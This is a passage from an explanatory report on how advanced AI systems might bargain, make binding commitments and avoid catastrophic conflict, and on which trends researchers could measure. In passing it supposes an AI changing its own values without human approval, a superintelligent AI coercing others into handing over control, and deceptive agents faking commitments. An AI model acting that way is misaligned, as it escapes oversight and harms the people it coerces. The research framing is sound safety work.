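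DiGiovanni is particularly concerned that early decisions will rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every agent at least as well off. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these improvements by default, but sees two ways the AIs might lose the opportunity.

In one, AIs lose the ability to make the change. Suppose a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to make later threats harmless. The developer could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. A badly worded exception might create a loophole for other changes, though DiGiovanni thinks the added risk would be small.

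In the other, AIs can still make the change, but their counterparts no longer have a reason to accept it. This could happen if an AI fixes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, because others may suspect that it demanded more because it expected conflict to be safer. But an agent that waits to commit may lose the chance to arrange a safe Pareto improvement, if these are harder to arrange once the other side has committed. Researchers don't yet know how serious this problem is, so it isn't clear whether committing early or waiting is safer.

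Earlier attitudes could persist even without a formal lock-in. DiGiovanni cites work by Cooper and colleagues on the view that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting. An agent has to judge a new decision theory using the attitudes it already has, so more thought may only make it more consistent. Whether later AIs want safe Pareto improvements could then depend on assumptions that people or early AIs made without much reflection.

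### Leaving the problem to wiser successors

The opposing view is that people should leave most of this research to more capable AI systems, which may soon be able to do it far faster than people can. An AI that is trying to do what its overseers want should also consult them before taking an irreversible step. Kokotajlo, though worried, expects that AIs will by default handle these disputes better than humans do. He thinks that even AIs with only human competence would most likely argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually establish a stable order.

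Another participant questioned the comparison because AIs that learn bargaining from people, or defer to them, may be no better at it than people are. The consequences of exploitation could also be worse. Human exploiters usually need their victims alive, working and not too rebellious, but a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

DiGiovanni argues for starting now partly because an AI can excel at solving problems alone, or at problems where everyone wants to cooperate, without having learned to handle a dispute in which each side gains by committing first. There may also be no single correct decision theory for capable agents to discover. And people will make some important choices before wiser AIs exist. For instance, a developer might train its system to insist on one idea of fairness and add no protection against counterparts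 with a different one.

The two positions are more similar than they seem. DiGiovanni, who expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, would let smarter AIs choose most of the bargaining strategy, as long as people first make sure that safeguards such as safe Pareto improvements remain available. Clifton similarly wants early systems to start from a position where they can still improve how they bargain, and suggests a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or prevent.

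Torges goes further and argues that today's developers have an advantage over their successors because they know less about who would benefit from each arrangement. The earlier dispute over 100 hours of computing time shows how this could work. The Nash solution split the hours evenly, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave two thirds to the side that could use them all. A developer that thinks it is equally likely to be on either side expects 50 hours under both rules, so it can accept whichever the other developer prefers. Once both know their sides, the choice of rule shifts 16.7 hours from one developer to the other.

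This advantage disappears if one developer is clearly ahead and can guess which rule will favor it. But when competition is close, as Torges points out, developers may fix their choices before they learn what their rivals have chosen. They might still converge by trial and error, repairing early systems that interact badly, but only if the failures are mild enough to learn from and there is enough time between generations.

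Uncertainty can also make a binding agreement possible, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains. Suppose two great powers each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to agree now on 5,000 each. An even split is acceptable to both only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%, so if they wait until one has almost won, the likely winner will refuse.

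Such a deal binds nobody until both sides accept it, so it is not a blind demand. Forethought acknowledges that an early deal could be unwise and that the means of enforcing it would be largely untested. But the example is a reason to postpone selectively: an agent can delay locking in its own demand while still seeking agreements that will be harder to reach later.

### Trends to track across model generations

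Researchers already follow some of the relevant abilities, but mostly not the ones that would show whether deciding is outpacing checking.

| Trend | What researchers measure today |
|---|---|
| Time needed to make a binding commitment | Apparently nobody tracks this across generations |
| Time needed to check a commitment, and the share of fakes that pass | They have measured how much secure hardware slows a model, but apparently not a complete check against a deceptive agent |
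| Ability to predict a counterpart | Separate studies test code reading and models of opponents, with no common series |
| Size of demands and willingness to cooperate | Affonso's comparison covers several generations, but without binding commitments |
| Willingness to give way to a bound counterpart | No published series appears to exist |
| Reasoning about safe Pareto improvements | The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark |

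DiGiovanni's group has the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, misunderstand other agents' incentives, or fail to investigate when they have the time and tools. The researchers would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. They also intend to track over time which research tasks models can do, but by default would keep that benchmark private so that AI companies don't train on it. DiGiovanni cautions that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.

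Researchers would learn most by taking the missing measurements on the same systems. For each generation, they could record how quickly agents bind themselves when they have a reason to, and how long another agent needs to confirm the commitment reliably. If the commitment rate multiplied by the confirmation delay kept rising, the danger of unseen commitments would be growing, even if agents were getting better at both committing and confirming. Researchers could also record which generation first makes binding demands reliably and which first inspects them reliably, since agents could do the most accidental damage between the two.

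Researchers could study the effect of a gap in capability by pairing each new model with older ones. In some trials, the older model would be committed to demanding 90 out of 100, and the new model would know this. If newer models gave in more often, a weaker agent could gain by committing before it had thought very much. If newer models refused more often, the researchers would need to check whether developers responded by building agents that demanded less.
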